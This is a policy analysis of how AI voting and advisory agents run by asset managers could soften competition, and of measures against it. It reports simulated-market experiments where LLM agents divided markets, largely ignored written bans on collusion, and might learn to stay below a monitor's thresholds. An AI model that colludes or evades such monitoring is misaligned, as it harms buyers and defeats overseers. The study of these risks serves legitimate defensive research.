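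The leak may not amount to an agreement, because A spoke to its shareholder in confidence and B may have received the plans without asking for them, in an otherwise ordinary list of suggestions. An agreement would be easier to infer if B replied with its own plans and the agent passed them to A. Section 7 might also apply to the manager, because it obtained A's plans through its shares and its agent used that access in a way that could weaken competition. The plaintiff would again have to address the question of purpose. B would be in more difficulty in Europe. If the authority could first show some collusion behind the message, European law would presume, as US law does not, that B acted on A's plans once it knew them, and B would have to object or report the matter to avoid liability.

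## Measures that could prevent harm, and their costs

An antitrust case usually starts after the harm has happened, and it depends on records that an asset manager may not have kept. Some economists and lawyers would rather prevent the harm by limiting what investors own or how they vote. Other measures would apply to the AI agent or to the company that supplies it.

### Limits on ownership

The best-known proposal is *A Proposal to Limit the Anti-Competitive Power of Institutional Investors* (Posner, Scott Morton and Weyl, 2017). Each year, the US antitrust agencies would list concentrated industries, mainly those with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) above 2,500. An investor holding more than 1 percent of a listed industry could own shares in only one company in it, or in a few small ones that together were no bigger than an average competitor. Asset managers would have to add up the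 holdings of all their funds. Index funds that gave up all influence over companies would be exempt.

Posner and colleagues used simulations to decide how many companies an investor should be able to hold. In one, five large funds each own 4 percent of each of the four companies in an industry, and each company's managers own 1 percent of it. If control is proportional to shareholding, common ownership adds about 7,400 points to the concentration index. If each fund moved its money into two of the companies, between 1,900 and 2,500 of those points would remain. If each fund chose only one company, none would.

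A fixed limit also avoids lawsuits in which one investor's liability can depend on what other people do. Suppose each of the four companies has an owner with 15 percent and no stake in the others, and a single fund owns 2 percent of all four. The fund adds only 130 points to the index. If one of the 15 percent owners then sells to small investors, the fund adds almost 2,000 points, although it hasn't traded a share.

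The cap would cost savers some diversification. Posner and colleagues assume that it would raise the yearly volatility of a typical portfolio from 15 to 15.25 percent, which they consider a pessimistic estimate. They value the extra risk at

½ × R × (0.1525² − 0.15²)

where R measures how much savers dislike risk. With R at 1, the cost is about 0.04 percent of the portfolio's value a year. They put the gain from stronger competition at 0.25 percent.

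Both figures depend on uncertain assumptions. If R is 3, the cost rises to 0.11 percent. The estimated gain depends on how well the concentration index, adjusted for shared owners, predicts firms' behavior, but the airline and cereal studies found that firms give rivals' profits less than full weight. If the true gain were less than a sixth of the estimate, the cap's cost would exceed the gain even with R at 1.

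Critics put the cost to savers higher. *An Analysis of Proposals to Restrict Institutional Ownership* (2019), from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, describes a simulation that BlackRock commissioned. A dollar invested in the S&P 500 in 1990 grew to $13.74 by 2017. In a million simulated portfolios with only one company from each concentrated industry, the unluckiest 5 percent ended with $12.61 or less and the luckiest 5 percent with $15.42 or more. A saver who ended with $12.61 earned about 0.3 percentage points a year less than the index, a gap more than three times the average fee on an index fund. But savers could avoid much of this risk by dividing their money among managers that had chosen different companies.

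The Committee also calculates that investors would have to sell $4 trillion of shares. This probably overstates the effect of Posner and colleagues' rule, because the calculation uses a wider definition of a concentrated industry, from a separate proposal by the legal scholar Einer Elhauge, and doesn't account for the exemption for passive index funds. Even under the narrower definition, 121 of the 206 industries in the Committee's data would qualify for the list.

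A more serious difficulty is that a single asset manager runs many funds with different aims. If Southwest suited its growth fund and American suited its value fund, the manager would have to pick one airline for both. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that a large manager could no longer offer a fund that bets on the recovery of the whole banking industry rather than of a single bank. Managers below the 1 percent limit could still offer one.

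A narrower rule might cause less disruption. Common ownership is generally higher within industries than across them, and Ederer and Tecu infer that policymakers could reduce investors' overlapping stakes in rivals without reducing index investing.

AI could offer a way around any cap on such stakes. Suppose twenty asset managers each own 1 percent of each of four airlines, which the cap allows. If they all let one provider's software vote their shares to protect their combined holdings, the airlines in effect have a common owner with a 20 percent stake. The problem could also return when savers spread their money across managers, because an AI representative with information about all of a client's accounts would again have a reason to protect all four airlines.

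### Limits on voting

To qualify for the exemption, an index fund would have to stop talking to companies' managers and directors, trade only by a published rule, and copy the way other shareholders vote. If the other shareholders split 70 to 30 on a pay plan, the fund would split its votes the same way. The asset manager would have to commit to the same conditions for its whole business.

When index managers copy other shareholders' votes, the shareholders who still decide for themselves gain influence. If index managers hold 20 percent of a company and all of them do this, a hedge fund with 5 percent controls 6.25 percent of the independently decided votes. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation warns that activists could then use a smaller stake to put short-term pressure on a company. Passive funds would also stop supervising company managers. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Are Index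 Funds Hampering Corporate Competition?* reports a study, co-authored by the finance professor Todd Gormley, in which companies owned largely by index funds had more independent directors and more equal voting rights.

On one account, though, common owners soften competition by being passive. Schmalz, one of the economists behind the original airline study, argues that common owners "need not do anything". According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, he thinks managers may hold back simply because they know their largest shareholders also own their rivals. A fund's promise to stay silent doesn't change what managers know. If weak pay incentives survive because large shareholders fail to object, as Antón and colleagues suggest, a commitment to passivity could let the harm continue.

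The effect of passivity would depend on who else owns the company. In the earlier example, airline A's founder and a fund with a stake in airline B each own 20 percent of A. If the fund gives up all influence, the founder is the only large owner who still has any, and the weight κ that A puts on B's profit falls from 0.5 to almost zero. If small investors own everything except the fund's stake, a passive fund leaves nobody to press the chief executive to compete. Passivity would therefore work best at companies with a strong, undiversified owner, which are also the companies where common ownership matters least.

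Partial passivity may be worse than either extreme, because it leaves room for selective omission, the mechanism that Hemphill and Kahan consider most plausible. A fund that never speaks can't choose when to stay silent, but one that still votes on pay and directors, as Vanguard may under its 2026 settlement, has more room to do so. Hemphill and Kahan also note that the usual studies of prices don't test for harm from general passivity.

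Passing votes through to clients is a milder measure, but few clients use the option. In Vanguard's pilot, 2 percent of eligible investors joined. If they owned 2 percent of a fund with a 6 percent stake in an airline, they would control 0.12 percent of the airline's votes. Clients who choose from a short list of voting policies may also rely on the same proxy adviser.

### Rules for the agent

An asset manager could adopt rules for its agents without waiting for a new law. The simplest is to tell the agent to judge each company by that company's value alone. In the earlier example, an agent with this goal voted for the pay plan that would probably lower fares. The instruction is easy to write, but later adjustments based on the whole portfolio's returns could undo it. Written bans on collusion have also had mixed results in market experiments, so an instruction may not be enough.

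Hiding the rest of the portfolio from the agent is a stronger measure, because the agent can't weigh holdings it doesn't know about. The manager would also have to hide its own name, or the agent could guess the other holdings or look them up in public filings.

This protection can lose a fund money in merger votes. Suppose a merger would save $60 million, and the buyer would pay $100 million more than the target is worth on its own. The buyer's shareholders would lose $40 million and the target's would gain $100 million. A fund that owns 6 percent of both companies would gain $3.6 million, but an agent that sees only the buyer would vote against the merger. Staff could make an exception for mergers, provided they checked that the gain came from lower costs and not from weaker competition.

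A manager could also use a separate agent for each rival, with no shared memory. The agent for airline A then couldn't see what airline B's executives had said. But separate copies of one model may still make similar decisions. If training made the model tend to advise against price wars, both copies will give that advice without communicating.

An agent might also realise that the other agent is a copy of itself. In the earlier game between two sellers, each earns 3 if both hold back and 1 if both expand. An agent does better to expand if it treats the other's choice as fixed, but if it expects the other to reach the same decision, it compares only 3 with 1 and holds back. This is a theoretical possibility, but separating the agents' memories would not prevent it.

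Barring agents from passing one company's plans to another costs little to implement and has little downside. The manager should enforce the ban through access controls, so that an agent advising company B can't open the notes on company A. An instruction not to repeat A's plans would still let the agent use them, for example by advising B to delay an aircraft order without explaining why.

Logs help prevent harm only indirectly, by letting a manager or an authority check whether the agent saw the fund's other holdings and rerun a decision with a different portfolio. The manager pays for storage and also takes on legal risk, because a plaintiff could use the logs. Unless the law requires logs, managers with something to hide have less reason than others to keep them.

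Human approval makes the most sense for votes on pay and mergers, and for any request to a company about capacity. If a tenth of the 100,672 proposals that J.P. Morgan Asset Management voted on in 2025 had needed approval, at 15 minutes each, the reviews would have taken about 2,500 hours, which is the work of one to two full-time employees. The firm could afford that, but 15 minutes is hardly enough time to work out how a bonus at one company would affect a competitor. An employee who sees only the agent's summary may approve almost everything.

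### Limits on providers

A provider that serves competing investors could keep each client's data separate. This would stop one client's confidential notes from shaping the advice given to another, but it would make the software somewhat less accurate. The RealPage settlement imposes a similar limit on rent-setting software. Even with separate data, a provider could still use public data to maximise its clients' joint profit. Preventing that would take a rule requiring the software to serve each client separately, and an authority would need a conduct test to check compliance.

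Limiting one provider's share of a market would reduce the effect of joint-profit software, since there would be fewer rivals whose profits it could protect. Two proxy advisers now have over 90 percent of their market, so a limit of 30 percent would require at least four advisers. The battery study found no clear effect below 30 percent, but nobody knows the right threshold for shareholder votes. A limit on each provider might change very little if several small providers built their products on the same language model.

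The evidence that using different models prevents coordination is weak. *Institutional AI* scored coordination from 0 to 4 in markets with two sellers and no rules. Pairs of the same model averaged 2.98, and mixed pairs averaged 3.22. Different models could still help in larger markets, as Lee found with one agent from each of four companies.

Firms could also keep a person in charge of some prices, but Collina and colleagues show why this may not restore competition. In one of their examples, four sellers charge the maximum price of 1 until somebody undercuts them, and 0.25 from then on. A person who undercuts them lowers the price, but buyers still pay 0.25 for something that costs nothing to produce.

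### An experiment with enforced rules

*Institutional AI* also tested whether outside enforcement could stop agents from coordinating. It used Lin and colleagues' market with two firms and two goods. The agents were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 times under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

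In the first condition, the agents had no rules. In the second, their instructions forbade them to collude, divide the market or restrict output, and warned that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, a separate program enforced the rules. It used fixed statistical tests to look for synchronised changes, concentrated production and specialisation. It first issued warnings, then fined firms 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and could finally suspend them from the market. The minimum fine was $200. Firms could earn relief from penalties by returning to a more balanced market. The program never changed the quantities the agents chose, and it recorded every action in a log that nobody could alter.

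The collusion score compares each run with the competitive outcome. It measures how far each firm specialises in one good and how far one firm dominates each good. A score of 0 means neither measure is above the competitive level, and 4 means severe market division.

| Condition | Average score | Runs with a score of 4 | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% | $79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% | $76,711 |
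| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 5.6% | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average score for all six pairs. The written ban made little difference overall, though the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two GPT-5 Mini agents.

The improvement came with frequent punishment, since reading the rules was not enough to make the agents comply. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it took action in 81 of the 90 runs.

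A bigger weakness is that the score measures much the same things that the program punished. The program sent firms notices telling them to diversify across goods, and diversifying lowers a firm's score. The study doesn't report how much buyers gained. Total profit fell by 16 percent, but the fines account for some of that fall. A lower score isn't always better for buyers, because specialisation can also save costs.

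The market was also unusually easy to police, because it had only two firms and the program could see every quantity and price. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, and leaves larger markets and direct communication to future work. The models tested are well behind the best available in December 2026, and stronger ones may be better at avoiding detection.

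The study gives a condition under which enforcement should deter coordination:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit from coordinating in each round, p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and S is the expected size of the penalty. In the airline example, each airline gains $1,400 a day when both charge $220. If an authority has a one in ten chance of detecting this each day, the penalty must be at least $14,000 to offset that gain.

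The same condition suggests that asset managers would be easy to deter if an authority could detect the problem. In the earlier example, voting to protect all four airlines was worth about $65 a year to the manager. With a 1 percent chance of detection, a $6,500 penalty would cancel the gain. But an authority can't calculate the competitive vote on a pay plan the way the program in the experiment could calculate competitive output. A firm in the experiment could also show within two rounds that it had changed, while an asset manager would need two years at one shareholder meeting a year.

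### The case for doing little now

The evidence of harm is disputed, and broad rules would affect savings that work well for millions of people. Index funds charged average fees of 0.09 percent in 2017, compared with 0.75 percent for actively managed share funds in 2018. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation cites an estimate that index funds save investors more than $20 billion a year in fees. Collins (2018), in *Proposal to Limit Institutional Investors Would Harm Millions*, argues that the one-company limit would upend people's retirement accounts. ICI, the trade association for US investment funds, sees no valid empirical basis for the claim that investment advisers harm competition by managing diversified portfolios. ICI's view goes too far, given the studies of fares and market entry, but uncertainty about the size of the harm is a good reason not to reorganise the ownership of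 most large companies.

New rules would also be hard to administer. According to the Cato Institute article, the antitrust agencies already struggle to define markets in a small number of merger cases, and the ownership cap would require them to do so for the whole economy every year. Investors would also have to monitor the concentration index themselves, because they would still face private lawsuits.

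An alternative is to enforce existing law. The Sling's *The Antitrust Agencies Should Take a More Muscular Approach to Common Ownership*, by the law professor John Kirkwood, recommends starting with a test case in a highly concentrated market with substantial common ownership and direct evidence of harm, ideally including proof that a common owner had acted to weaken competition. The coal lawsuit has since shown that a court will at least hear a case of this kind. Existing law is less useful when a provider combines its clients' interests without telling them.

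Some critics would give investors more protection. Rubinfeld (2018) calls the ownership cap "overly stringent" and worries that it would discourage investors from supervising companies. He and Rock have proposed legal protection for investors that own less than 15 percent of each company, have no board seats and limit themselves to normal governance, which includes discussing executive pay. This would remove much of the uncertainty that discourages useful stewardship. But it would also reduce the legal risk that now outweighs an asset manager's very small motive to soften competition, just as AI is making that motive easier to act on.

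The case for waiting is strongest for ownership caps, which would be costly to reverse. It is much weaker for access controls, logs and separate client data, which cost little and which an asset manager can drop if they turn out to be useless.

### Measures and what they block

The table covers three routes to harm: a common owner's influence over companies (including any plans it passes between them), coordination that agents learn, and reliance on a shared provider.

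| Measure | Route it could block | Main weakness | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership cap | Owner's influence | Many small investors can use one provider | Proposed, with calculations by its supporters |
| Full passivity | Owner's influence through votes and talks | May leave managers unsupervised | Proposed |
| Votes passed to clients | Owner's influence through votes | Few clients take part | Pilots have run, but without testing the effect on competition |
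| Judging each company alone | Owner's influence | Later adjustment can undo it | Proposed |
| Hiding the portfolio | Owner's influence | The model may guess the client | Proposed |
| Separate agents for rivals | Owner's influence, including leaked plans | Copies may decide alike | Proposed |
| Ban on relaying plans | Owner's influence through leaked plans | Advice can reveal plans indirectly | Proposed |
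| Logs and human approval | All three, indirectly | Staff may approve without checking | Proposed |
| Separate client data | Shared provider | Public data may be enough | RealPage must limit data use; effect unknown |
| Limit on a provider's share | Shared provider | Several brands may use one model | Proposed; the battery study suggests that share matters |
| Different models | Learned coordination; shared provider | Capable models often decide alike | Tested in simulated markets, with mixed results |
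| Written ban on collusion | Learned coordination | Agents may ignore it | Tested in simulated markets, with mixed results |
| Enforced market rules | Learned coordination | Agents may satisfy the measure without helping buyers | One simulated market with two firms, where market division fell |
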